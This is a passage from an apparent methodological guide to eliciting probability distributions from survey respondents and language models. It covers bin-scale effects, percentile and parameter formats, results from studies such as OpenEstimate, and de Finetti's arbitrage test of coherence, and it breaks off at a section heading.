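Becker and colleagues measured the effect for inflation. In December 2021, they randomly assigned a representative US sample to 13 versions of the New York Fed's question, with about 100 people per version. Some versions moved the scale up or down, some stretched or compressed it, and others split or merged bins near zero. The table shows five of the versions, with averages calculated from fitted curves.

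| Version | Range between the open bins | Average forecast (%) | Average standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −12 to 12% | 5.56 | 3.08 |
| Moved down by 12 | −24 to 0% | −0.32 | 3.78 |
| Moved up by 12 | 0 to 24% | 8.15 | 3.54 |
| Half as wide | −6 to 6% | 4.55 | 1.84 |
| Twice as wide | −24 to 24% | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The figure of −0.32% is partly an artefact. That version put all positive inflation into one open bin, so the average depends on where the researchers assumed the bin ended. The probability of deflation doesn't depend on that assumption, since every scale in the comparison has an edge at zero. It was 9.3% on the original scale, 35.7% on the scale moved down by 12 points, and about 3% on the scale moved up by 12.

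The standard deviation changed because respondents used about six bins on average, however wide the bins were, so doubling the width roughly doubled their apparent uncertainty. Professionals may do something similar. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters halved the width of its inflation bins in 2014, and Vansteenberghe finds that this accounts for a break in the data that one could easily attribute to the Federal Reserve's announcement of an inflation target in 2012.

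Splitting bins had a smaller effect. When Becker and colleagues split the two bins between −2% and 2% into four, the average probability of that range rose from 13.0% to 17.3%, a borderline significant difference. The range went from 2 of 10 bins to 4 of 12, so under the formula above, the rise implies a λ of about 0.32. With that λ, the five deflation bins on the original scale should have received at least 16%, but they received 9.3%. Sampling error could explain much of the gap, but the formula is best treated as a rough guide.

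The main results also held in a much larger sample. Germany's central bank put three versions of the question to 4,094 people in June 2022. Moving the scale up by 4 points reduced the probability people gave to deflation from 7.1% to 3.7%. Dividing the scale more finely near zero raised the probability they gave to inflation between −2% and 2% from 5.7% to 8.8%.

The scale could affect people in two ways. They may favour the middle of any scale and spread their answers over it by habit, or they may reasonably treat it as information, because a central bank that centres its question on zero appears to think inflation near zero is plausible. There is some evidence for each. Shifting the scale had no clear effect on the point forecasts that respondents gave afterwards, which suggests that it changed how they filled in the table and not what they expected. But moving the scale down by 12 points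 had more than twice the effect of moving it up by 12. This fits the second explanation better, because a fixed habit would work equally in both directions, while people who expected positive inflation would learn more from a scale far below it. Financial literacy and education did little to reduce the scale's effect.

One remedy, proposed in *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Dürsch and colleagues, 2025), is to centre the bins on each person's own point forecast. A researcher can do the same with a model by asking for a best guess in one conversation and using it to build the scale in another. But the scale may pull the distribution towards the earlier guess, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the model has one consistent forecast.

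### Does filling in every bin reduce overconfidence?

People's 90% intervals usually contain the true value much less than 90% of the time. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, argued that asking for probabilities over a full set of bins would help, because it makes people consider values they would otherwise overlook. They asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead as a 90% interval, as a 5th and a 95th percentile, and as probabilities for nine bins. Intervals from the first two formats contained the actual temperature 73.8% of the time, while the 90% intervals that the researchers computed from the bins contained it 88.3% of the time.

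In a second experiment, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington, DC. Only 29.2% of the directly stated intervals contained the outcome, compared with 73.9% of those computed from bins. But these hit rates come from very few independent outcomes. The actual temperatures were all between 67 and 73°F in the first experiment and between 31 and 40°F in the second, so one unusually warm or cold spell could have changed the results for nearly everyone.

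The second experiment also varied the bins, and intervals from 10-degree bins were about 33 degrees wide whether the scale covered 100 or 200 degrees. But when the researchers varied the number of bins and the range of the scale together, both affected interval width. As in the inflation experiments, bin width seems to matter more than the range of the scale.

Bins may therefore widen intervals without making anyone less confident. Someone who thinks a temperature below 40°F is impossible may still write 2% because the form has a box for it. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) tested this with ten preregistered studies. Participants made a best guess, such as how many points a football team would score, and a random subset then assigned probabilities to a set of bins. Everyone then answered the same questions about how likely their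 guess was to be right, and in one study they could bet on it. Filling in the bins sometimes made no difference but usually increased confidence. Hu and Simmons conclude that spreading probability over outcomes tends to reinforce what people already believe.

The two sets of results can both be right, since one concerns the width of computed intervals and the other concerns people's confidence in a best guess. For a language model, better coverage from bins would be useful whatever the cause. But it might come from a habit of putting some probability in every bin, and the coverage would then depend on the number of bins. Bins are also less reliable than quantiles. Zhu and colleagues had 1,147 people answer forecasting questions in both formats, and the correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last rounds was 0.26 for bins and 0.58 for quantiles.

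### What researchers have tested on language models

Language models often write round probabilities. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the probability that an item belonged to a category, using 11 sets of yes-or-no questions. Across all 11 sets, Claude 3.0 Sonnet wrote only 16 different values, Amazon's Nova Pro wrote 23, and a version of Qwen wrote 21. Most of these values ended in 0 or 5. The token probabilities for Qwen's yes-or-no answers took 41,671 different values, so the model could make much finer distinctions than its written numbers showed. Beyazit and colleagues suspect that models learn the habit from people, who also prefer round numbers.

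More detailed instructions made the numbers more varied but worse at separating "yes" items from "no" items. Qwen gave 28 distinct values with a simple prompt and 179 with a very specific one. The chance that a randomly chosen "yes" item got a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" item fell from 79% to 66%, where 50% is guessing. Asking for numbers from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 made little difference.

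In a table of bins, rounding would distort the tails most. A 2% chance of deflation would become either 0%, which rules it out, or 5%, which more than doubles it. Averaging repeated answers can help if the model sometimes writes 0 and sometimes 5, but not if it always writes the same number. However, the rounding was observed in single probabilities of categories from models that are now old, and a current model filling in a table that must add up to 100% may behave differently.

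There is also evidence that models fail to add probabilities when answers are merged. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) studied vision decision models, which take an image and return a probability for each answer on a list. They merged some of the answers into "A or B" and asked again. Over 3,427 merged answers, the smallest model gave the combination 11.5 percentage points less on average than the sum of its parts. In 31% of cases, the combination got at least 5 points less than its most likely part alone, which no coherent set of probabilities allows. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, had an average shortfall of 5.4 points.

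Partition dependence predicts this direction, since merging two options leaves them with one equal share instead of two. But a pull towards equal shares can't explain the worst cases. Asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog, the smallest model gave "upper left" a probability of 98% among three options. When Noh and colleagues merged that answer with "bottom right", the model gave the combination 31%. With two options left, that pull could lower the probability towards 50% but not below it. The model seems to have had trouble with the merged wording itself.

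Noh and colleagues reduced the problem by training the smallest model on regrouped questions with consistent target probabilities. The average distance between its regrouped and original answers fell from 14.8 to 5.8 points. Ordinary training on correct answers did not reduce the problem. Noh and colleagues also cite two studies in which probabilities similarly failed to add up on text questions.

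All of this evidence concerns categories. Numerical bins could be harder for a model, because "2 to 6%" doesn't mention "2 to 4%" and "4 to 6%", whereas the merged options in these tests listed their parts. Noh and colleagues did not test merged options that leave out their parts. Or numerical bins could be easier, because a model may recognise the arithmetic of ranges more easily than the logic of "or". No published study appears to have moved or split numerical bins and measured how a language model's distribution changes. HouseholdBench, for instance, scores predictions on an existing survey's bins.

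### Splitting a bin and shifting the edges

Anyone with access to a model can run the missing experiment on their own question. It needs three versions of the scale:

- the original, with edges at 0, 2, 4 and 6%;
- a split version, which divides "2 to 4%" into "2 to 3%" and "3 to 4%";
- a shifted version, with edges at 2, 4, 6 and 8%.

When the bins shift by a whole bin width, the versions share edges, so the researcher can compare F(2), F(4) and F(6) without interpolating. If the edges moved by 1 point instead, coherence would require only that F(3) lie between F(2) and F(4), which in the earlier example is anywhere from 25 to 65%. A difference between interpolated curves might then come from the linear interpolation rather than from the model.

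The table shows what a respondent with the example's original answers would say on each scale if the equal-shares formula held exactly with λ = 0.15.

| Probability of inflation up to | Original (%) | Split (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 4.5 | no edge |
| 2% | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| 4% | 65 | 66 | 62 |
| 6% | 90 | 90.5 | 87 |

Splitting the "2 to 4%" bin raises its probability from 40 to 42%. Splitting one of five bins in two raises its equal share from 1/5 to 2/6, so λ is roughly the rise in probability divided by 0.133. Shifting the scale up lowers the cumulative probability at all three shared points and raises the median from 3.25 to 3.4%. A coherent respondent would give the same figures in every column, and a bettor could profit from any difference.

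Effects of this size are easy to confuse with ordinary variation between replies. Each of the three versions should therefore be run many times, each time in a separate conversation, with the same temperature and otherwise identical prompts. If the answers for F(4) have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two versions' mean answers has a standard error of 1 point with 50 replies per version. That is enough to detect the shift in the table, but detecting the split would take several hundred replies. Comparing two separate sets of replies to the original version shows how large a difference arises by chance. The test should also cover several quantities, since a model may have memorised typical figures for US inflation but not for a less familiar series.

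If the shifted scale moves the answers, a fourth version can help explain why. It uses the shifted edges but adds a sentence saying they were chosen at random and carry no information about inflation. If the effect disappears, the model was probably treating the scale as evidence. If it remains, averaging the CDFs from several scales, some shifted up and some down, will cancel part of the bias, and the spread between the curves gives a rough lower limit on the error to expect from any one of them.

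## Asking for quantiles, intervals or parameters

With bins, the researcher chooses the ranges, and that choice can affect the answer. In other formats, the model supplies the values itself, either at fixed percentiles, as the two ends of an interval, or as the parameters of a named distribution. The shorter the answer, the more the researcher has to assume to turn it into a full distribution.

### Values at fixed percentiles

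A percentile question fixes the probabilities and leaves the values blank:

> Fill in each blank with a rate in percent. There is a 5% chance that US inflation in 2027 will be ___ or less. There is a 25% chance that it will be ___ or less. (Repeat for 50%, 75% and 95%.)

Suppose a model gives 1.2%, 2.0%, 2.7%, 3.5% and 5.0% as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of inflation. These are five points on the CDF, and the researcher can join them with straight lines, as with bins. The probability that inflation is at most 3% is then 50 + 25 × (3.0 − 2.7)/(3.5 − 2.7), or about 59%. The researcher still has to assume a shape for the tails below 1.2% and above 5.0%, but each tail contains only 5% of the probability, while an open-ended bin can contain much more. Bins are still better when one threshold matters, since the researcher can put an edge there.

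The typical fault is percentiles out of order, such as a 25th percentile of 2.0 and a median of 1.8. Sorting the numbers always produces a valid distribution, but it is reasonable only if the whole list runs from high to low, since the model then probably treated "or less" as "or more". Otherwise sorting hides an error, and it is better to ask again, as it is when bins are far from adding up to 100%. Two equal percentiles are coherent, but if the 25th and the 50th are both 2.0, the answer gives inflation of exactly 2.0% a probability of at least 25%, probably because of rounding.

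People also make these mistakes. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, some participants who were asked for percentiles entered their five values in reverse order. Others entered values that rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if they were giving probabilities rather than outcomes. Participants made more errors and showed more signs of confusion with percentiles than with bins.

Percentiles were nevertheless much better at identifying good forecasters. Participants completed five forecasting surveys built from sets of six questions. They answered the same two sets in the first and last surveys, with the formats swapped, and three other sets in between. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people, up to a maximum of 1. In the first survey, alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 for percentiles and from 0.06 to 0.50 for bins. Accuracy in the three middle surveys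 explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the other two for percentiles and 17% for bins.

Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from scoring. Most bin forecasts get similar, good scores when the outcome is close to what people expected. When it is a surprise, the only perfect scores go to poor forecasters who happened to put an extreme probability on the right bin. Both problems would also affect language models, so percentiles may be the better format for ranking models on a small number of questions. But the study used only five bins per question and a different scoring rule for each format, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how the question is asked. It also measured how consistent people's accuracy was, so it doesn't show that percentiles make forecasts more accurate.

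### A single interval

An interval question asks for two numbers:

> Give a lower and an upper bound for US inflation in 2027. There should be a 5% chance that inflation is below the lower bound and a 5% chance that it is above the upper bound.

The two bounds of a 90% interval are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the rest of the distribution has to come from an assumed family. For a normal distribution, the mean is the midpoint and the standard deviation is the interval's width divided by 3.29, because 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. If the model also gives a best guess far from the midpoint, a normal distribution is the wrong choice.

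Bounds are of little use without a probability level. If a model writes that inflation will probably be "between 2 and 4%", the researcher can't tell which level applies. Under a normal distribution, the standard deviation is 1.48 percentage points if this is a 50% interval, 0.61 if it is 90%, and 0.51 if it is 95%. However, putting a level in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) requested levels from 90 to 99.8%, and coverage barely changed.

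The phrase "a 90% interval" is ambiguous. It can mean the range that leaves 5% of the probability on each side, or the shortest range that contains 90%. If the distribution has a long upper tail, both ends of the shortest range are lower than those of the range with equal tails. Naming the probability in each tail removes the ambiguity. Duke University does this when it asks financial officers for a low value that the outcome has a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high value that it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Researchers have since put these questions to GPT-4o.

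The term "confidence interval" is also best avoided. In statistics, it means a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in a given share of repeated samples. A model answering from memory has no sample, and the term could prompt it to recall a published survey's margin of error instead of giving its own uncertainty. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) used the term. One of its questions asked for a value, a lower bound and an upper bound for the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious.

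Some models often failed to give the three numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an invalid reply to fewer than 2% of the 400 questions, while GPT-5-mini did so for 21 to 34%, depending on its reasoning setting. Most invalid replies were refusals or requests for clarification. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed on none of the questions at the highest setting but on 88.8% at the lowest, because it used up its 2,000-token allowance before answering.

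Missing answers can make a model look better than it is. At the low setting, Gemini 3 Pro skipped 21.5% of the questions, and those it answered tended to be easier, so it scored better than at the high setting, where it answered everything. Comparisons between models should therefore use only questions that all of them answered.

### A named distribution and its parameters

A parameter question asks the model to choose a family of distributions and supply the numbers that define it. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, used this format for a benchmark of estimation questions. A shorter version of their prompt would be:

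> Choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution to describe your uncertainty about the average price of a cup of coffee in Chicago, in dollars. Name the distribution and give its parameters.

When a language model gives the parameters of a named distribution, its answer defines the full distribution, so no fitting is necessary. A normal distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its quantiles are μ + zσ, where z is −1.645 for the 5th percentile, 0 for the median and 1.645 for the 95th. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, so it is always positive and has a longer upper tail. Its parameters μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, and its quantiles are exp(μ + zσ). A beta distribution describes a proportion between 0 and 1. Its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean, the distribution is narrower when α + β is larger.

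Lognormal parameters are easy to get wrong. For a median of $30, μ should be ln 30, or about 3.4. If the model writes μ = 30, the median is exp(30), about 10 trillion dollars, as Renda and colleagues warn in their prompt. The error is harder to notice with smaller numbers because the result may look plausible. If the median price of a coffee is $3 and the model writes μ = 3, the distribution's median is about $20. Asking for the median in dollars as well and comparing it with exp(μ) can reveal the error.

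Units cause similar errors. When a question asks for an answer in millions of dollars, a model may write 3,500,000 instead of 3.5. Renda and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, out of most of their analysis because it made such mistakes, and its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models'.

Asking for a mean and a standard deviation on the ordinary scale avoids logarithms in the answer. For a mean m and a standard deviation s, the lognormal parameters are

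σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2.

Renda and colleagues' prompts include an example about the average revenue of small businesses in a region, with a mean of $250,000 and a standard deviation of $150,000. A lognormal distribution with these values has a median of about $214,000 and a most likely value, or mode, of about $158,000. The prompt describes the requested mean as the "most likely value", so a model could reasonably give either $158,000 or $250,000 for the same belief. A prompt should ask for either the mean or the mode and define it.

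### Models in the place of experts

Stated parameters may also reflect convention more than knowledge. Selby and colleagues compared models with six psychologists whom other researchers had interviewed about typical effect sizes in their fields. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Most models centred their distributions on 0.2 to 0.25, but GPT-4 centred them on about 0.5. Mistral 7B always chose a t distribution, which is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and set its degrees of freedom, the parameter that controls the tails, to 30. A version of Llama always used 5. These fixed values suggest that the models were repeating conventions from statistical code rather than estimating how likely extreme effects are.

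For correlations, several models gave beta distributions with α and β both below 1, which produces a "bathtub" shape, high at both ends and low in the middle. This shape implies that a typical correlation is more likely to be close to 0 or 1 than in between, which is odd for psychology and differed greatly from the experts' answers. The models may have used small parameters to express uncertainty without accounting for the shape. Plotting a stated distribution before using it reveals this problem.

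The models also differed in confidence. Selby and colleagues asked for beta distributions on 25 tasks in fields such as healthcare, marketing and education, and used α + β as a rough measure of how many observations each answer was equivalent to. The GPT models gave narrower distributions than the Llama models, and Mistral 7B sometimes gave an α of 1,000 or more. When α and β are both 1,000, the standard deviation is only about 1 percentage point. Confidence varied more between models than between tasks, so the width of a distribution depended more on the model than on how much was known about the subject.

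Selby and colleagues asked language models for distributions of daily temperature and rainfall in December in 25 cities, then counted how many days of weather data a simple statistical model needed to predict better than they did. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum for calculating a standard deviation. The language models did slightly better for large cities, which probably appear more often in their training data, but showed no strong advantage for English-speaking countries.

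### Fitting a lognormal to three percentiles

A safer way to get a lognormal distribution is to ask for percentiles in ordinary units and calculate the parameters in code. Another example in Renda and colleagues' prompts, for the average home price in a metropolitan area, has a 5th percentile of $280,000, a median of $420,000 and a 95th percentile of $680,000. In thousands of dollars, a lognormal distribution with these percentiles would satisfy

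- ln 280 = μ − 1.645σ
- ln 420 = μ
- ln 680 = μ + 1.645σ

Three equations in two unknowns may have no solution. These have one only if the median is the square root of 280 × 680, which is 436, but the median here is 420. The lower half of the distribution therefore gives σ = ln(420/280)/1.645 = 0.247, while the upper half gives σ = ln(680/420)/1.645 = 0.293.

The usual compromise is a least-squares fit to the logarithms. Here μ is the average of the three logarithms, 6.066, and σ is ln(680/280)/(2 × 1.645), or 0.270. The fitted 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 276, 431 and 671, all within 3% of the stated values. The fitted quartiles are 359 and 517, compared with 350 and 520 in the example, which the fit didn't use. The mismatch is small enough to come from rounding to the nearest 20. The fitted curve can also be used to calculate other probabilities, such as the 11% probability that the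 average price is above $600,000.

Larger mismatches suggest different problems. The table compares the example with two invented answers.

| Stated 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | σ from the lower half | σ from the upper half | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280, 420, 680 | 0.247 | 0.293 | Close to lognormal |
| 280, 480, 680 | 0.328 | 0.212 | Symmetric, so a normal distribution fits exactly |
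| 280, 420, 1,200 | 0.247 | 0.638 | Upper tail too long for a lognormal |

The least-squares lognormal for the last row has a median of 521 and puts only 31% of the probability below 420, where the model put 50%. The long tail may be genuine, reflecting a small chance of a housing boom, for example, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Asking again in a new conversation helps to distinguish these explanations. If the long tail persists, the researcher can use σ = 0.247 below the median and σ = 0.638 above it, which matches all three percentiles but makes the density jump at the median.

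Fitting software returns a curve even when the fit is poor, so researchers should report the largest gap between the stated and fitted percentiles. This check does not work for an interval or a pair of parameters, because a two-parameter family can always match two numbers exactly.

### An average or an individual

A question about "the weight of US adults with diabetes" could be about the group's average weight or the weight of one person chosen at random, and these have different distributions. Suppose a model's best estimate of the average is 90 kg, and its uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 3 kg. Its 90% interval for the average is 85 to 95 kg. Individual weights vary much more, say with a standard deviation of 20 kg. The variance for one random person is the sum of the two variances, 3² + 20² = 409, so the standard deviation is about 20.2 kg and the 90% interval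 is 57 to 123 kg.

A vague prompt can leave unclear whether the researcher wants an interval for the average or for an individual, and either could be a correct answer. The model would look far too cautious if it gave the wider interval for an individual when the researcher wanted the average, and very overconfident if it did the reverse. When Selby and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the systolic blood pressure of a randomly selected person, it gave a normal distribution with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. That distribution describes variation among people and would be much too wide for a national average. Forecasts have the same ambiguity, since the average return on shares over the next 30 years is much less uncertain than the return next year.

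The prompts in Renda and colleagues' benchmark state that the distribution should cover uncertainty about the population's average, not variation among its members. But some of their examples mix the two. One asks about the average revenue of small businesses, yet justifies its lognormal shape by noting that some businesses earn much more than the median. Another, about the share of online shoppers who complete a purchase, attributes its spread to differences between customer segments. A model that follows the examples more closely than the instruction would give distributions that are too wide. Prompt writers should therefore check their examples as carefully as their instructions.

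### What OpenEstimate found

Renda and colleagues wanted questions with known answers that models could not simply have memorised, so they calculated averages for randomly chosen subgroups in three datasets. One such subgroup is US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Of the 178 resulting statistics, 43 cover jobs and salaries (from Glassdoor), 61 cover company finance (from PitchBook) and 74 cover health (from NHANES, a US government survey). Nineteen describe a whole dataset, and the rest describe subgroups defined by one to three criteria.

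They compared each model's distribution with an estimate based on a few randomly drawn members of the same subgroup, such as five patients. The table shows how often the mean of OpenAI o4-mini's distribution was closer to the true value than the sample estimate.

| Sample size | Glassdoor (%) | PitchBook (%) | NHANES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0 | 50.8 | 74.3 |
| 10 | 21.7 | 50.8 | 59.5 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 49.2 | 47.3 |
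| 30 | 8.7 | 50.8 | 37.8 |

Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's distribution is about as informative as five observations, but this varies greatly by subject. For health, o4-mini was about as good as a sample of 10 to 20 people, and for salaries it was worse than a sample of five job postings. The constant rate for company finance is probably due to a few firms raising enormous sums, which means even the average of 30 firms can be far off.

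The model's answers were more useful when combined with data. Renda and colleagues used the same sample to update two starting distributions, one from o4-mini and one that was almost flat. Starting from the model's distribution gave a better estimate in 50 to 82% of cases, depending on the dataset and sample size. In the health data, its advantage disappeared by 30 observations.

The researchers judged whole distributions by dividing each model's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by that of the five-observation estimate. A ratio below 1 means the model did better.

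| Model | Glassdoor | NHANES | PitchBook |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.56 | 19.17 | 2.74 |

Only o3-mini had a ratio below 1, and only slightly below, on company finance. On health, o4-mini's mean beat the small sample in 74% of cases, yet its CRPS was 17% worse. These results can differ because every win counts equally, whatever the margin, while a few large or overconfident errors can dominate an average. The ratio is also calculated from averaged scores, which gives more weight to statistics expressed in large numbers.

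Within a single model's answers, wider stated distributions tended to go with larger errors on health questions, but not consistently on salaries or company finance. On company finance, the models were more confident but less accurate than the five-observation estimate. Even the best models needed three standard deviations either side of the mean to include 80% of the true values on these questions, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. In all three datasets, the models tended to estimate too high, with more than a quarter of the true values falling in the lowest quarter of the stated distributions.

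Renda and colleagues then asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for parameters directly, for five percentiles, or for a mean and standard deviation. The format made no consequential difference to accuracy, calibration or stated uncertainty, and neither did changing the system prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning. This suggests that the models' errors came mostly from what they knew about the quantities rather than from the answer format. But the test covered only two models, both now old, and all three prompts offered the same families of distributions and gave the same warning about averages. The test did not include bins or single intervals.

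If the formats perform about equally, the choice can depend on which one makes errors easiest to catch. Five percentiles in ordinary units are a good default because they avoid logarithms and provide more numbers than a two-parameter curve needs, so the extra ones can be used to check the fit.

### Results from newer models

Later studies confirm that stated widths are the weaker part of the answer. Hobor and colleagues also asked about subgroups in health and salary data, personality traits and national health statistics. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Mistaking questions about averages for questions about individuals can't explain this, since it would have made the intervals too wide. More capable models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 compared with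 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals somewhat wider but did not significantly improve coverage.

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for means and standard deviations of regression coefficients. A coefficient measures how much an outcome, such as a house price, changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. The 95% intervals contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. When Zou and Liu replaced the features' names with meaningless labels, Opus gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. Gemini's means were also at or near 0, but most of its standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.5, so it expressed more confidence than Opus even though the labels carried no information.

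Much of the error arose because the models tended to give each feature's overall association with the outcome instead of its effect with the other features held fixed. Larger houses, for example, also tend to have more bathrooms, so the overall association between size and price includes part of the value of the bathrooms. Asking explicitly for the effect with other features fixed did not solve the problem in tests on Gemini. The prompt needs to define the quantity clearly, but that may not be enough. A few questions with known answers can show which quantity the model is estimating.

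Averaging 20 replies from Gemini did not improve accuracy over a single reply either. The errors in different replies had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even across the two companies' models and reworded prompts. A researcher who treated the 20 replies as independent estimates would get a much narrower distribution around the same wrong value.

The central estimates can still be useful when data are scarce. Zou and Liu tested Gemini on New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the model to have seen. When only 20 sales were available, Gemini's means reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional method, but this advantage was gone by 100 sales. On 18 other problems, the means helped in six and hurt in four. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), Claude Opus estimated other AI systems' accuracy on named benchmarks.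 Over 71 cases, its estimates were as accurate as those obtained by grading about eight of each system's answers, a little more than the five observations in OpenEstimate.

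## Checking whether the answers contradict one another

Some contradictions between a model's answers are visible in two or three numbers, but others appear only when many answers are compared. A betting theorem published by the statistician Bruno de Finetti in 1937 gives a way to detect all of them and measure their size.

### Checks on a few numbers

| Answers about next year's inflation | What coherence requires | A contradiction |
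|---|---|---|
| Bins | The probabilities add up to 100% | 5, 20, 45, 25 and 10% |
| An event and its complement | The two probabilities add up to 100% | 60% for "above 3%", 50% for "3% or less" |
| Percentiles | The values never fall as the level rises | Median of 2.7%, 75th percentile of 2.5% |
| Intervals | A range is at least as likely as any range inside it | 90% for 2 to 3%, 50% for 1 to 4% |
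| Bins and a percentile | Both fit the same CDF | 65% below 4%, 75th percentile of 3.8% |

If two intervals each leave equal probability on both sides, the 50% interval must also lie inside the 90% interval.

The answers in the last row contradict each other however the probability is spread within the bins. The probability that inflation is at most 4% is 65%, so the probability that it is at most 3.8% can't be higher than that, and the 75th percentile must be at least 4%. But a stated median of 3.5% is coherent with bins that put 25% below 2% and 65% below 4%. Straight-line interpolation gives a median of 3.25%, but other distributions with the same bin probabilities have a median of 3.5%.

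These checks are harder to pass when each question is asked in a separate conversation, and the answers can then be very inconsistent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) had an open Qwen model answer 1,500 factual questions 16 times each and state how likely each answer was to be right. Only one of the different answers to a question can be right, so their probabilities should total no more than 100%, but the totals differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points on average.

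### The largest guaranteed profit

Checking pairs of answers can miss contradictions that involve three or more, so a general test has to use all the answers at once. Suppose a model has stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events. These events divide the possible results into elementary outcomes, with two results in the same elementary outcome if exactly the same events happen in both. Bins with edges at 0, 2, 4 and 6% give five elementary outcomes, one for each bin. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in elementary outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't.

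Now let a bettor trade at the model's probabilities. A stake of bᵢ on event i costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens. A negative stake means selling the ticket instead of buying it. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the profit in the worst outcome as large as possible:

arbitrage profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor with a sure profit could double it by doubling every bet. Finding the largest sure profit within that limit is a linear program, which maximises a number t subject to the profit in every outcome being at least t. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

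De Finetti proved that the answers are coherent exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a profit. One direction is easy to prove. If a single distribution fits all the answers, every ticket costs its expected payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an expected profit of zero, so it can't make money in every outcome.

The other direction follows from rewriting the profit in three steps:

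1. For given stakes, the profit in the worst outcome equals the lowest expected profit under any probability distribution π over the outcomes, because an average can't be lower than its lowest component.
2. The expected profit is linear in the stakes and in π, so the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places.
3. For a given π, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between its probability under π and the model's answer.

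The result is

arbitrage profit = min over π of max over i of |π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ|,

where π(Eᵢ) is the probability of event i under π. The profit is therefore also the smallest adjustment that makes the answers coherent. If it is 0.01, the researcher can remove every contradiction by changing no answer by more than 1 percentage point, and no smaller limit would be enough. If it is zero, some distribution reproduces the answers exactly, which completes the proof.

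Andrews and Sarkar (2026) derive the measure this way in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (a "Dutch book" is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit). In their example, they asked a model about a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third.

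A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor's winnings cover the payout on the ticket sold. If it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor makes 0.0111 either way. Raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by the same amount makes the three answers consistent.

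The same program can combine formats, because a 75th percentile of 3.8% means a 75% probability of "at most 3.8%". Suppose the bins give a 25% probability to inflation of 4 to 6% and 10% to anything higher. A bettor can sell a third of a ticket on each of these two bins and on "at most 3.8%". The bettor collects a third of 110% but pays out on at most one ticket, so the guaranteed profit is a third of 10%, or 0.033.

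The link with adjustments also shows how much incoherence rounding can cause. Rounding to whole percentages moves each answer by at most half a percentage point, so it can't produce a profit above 0.005. Rounding to the nearest 5%, as the older models in Beyazit and colleagues' tests often seemed to do, can produce a profit of up to 0.025.

Adding questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so the figures for two models are comparable only if both answered the same questions. For a given set of answers, though, a model that passes the arbitrage test can't fail any other coherence test, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*.

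The main practical limit on checking all the answers together is the number of elementary outcomes. Ten thresholds for one quantity create only 11 outcomes, but ten quantities with four bins each create more than a million. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes checking small groups of related answers instead, which is fast but can miss contradictions that only appear across larger groups.

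### Fifteen models and the next day's return

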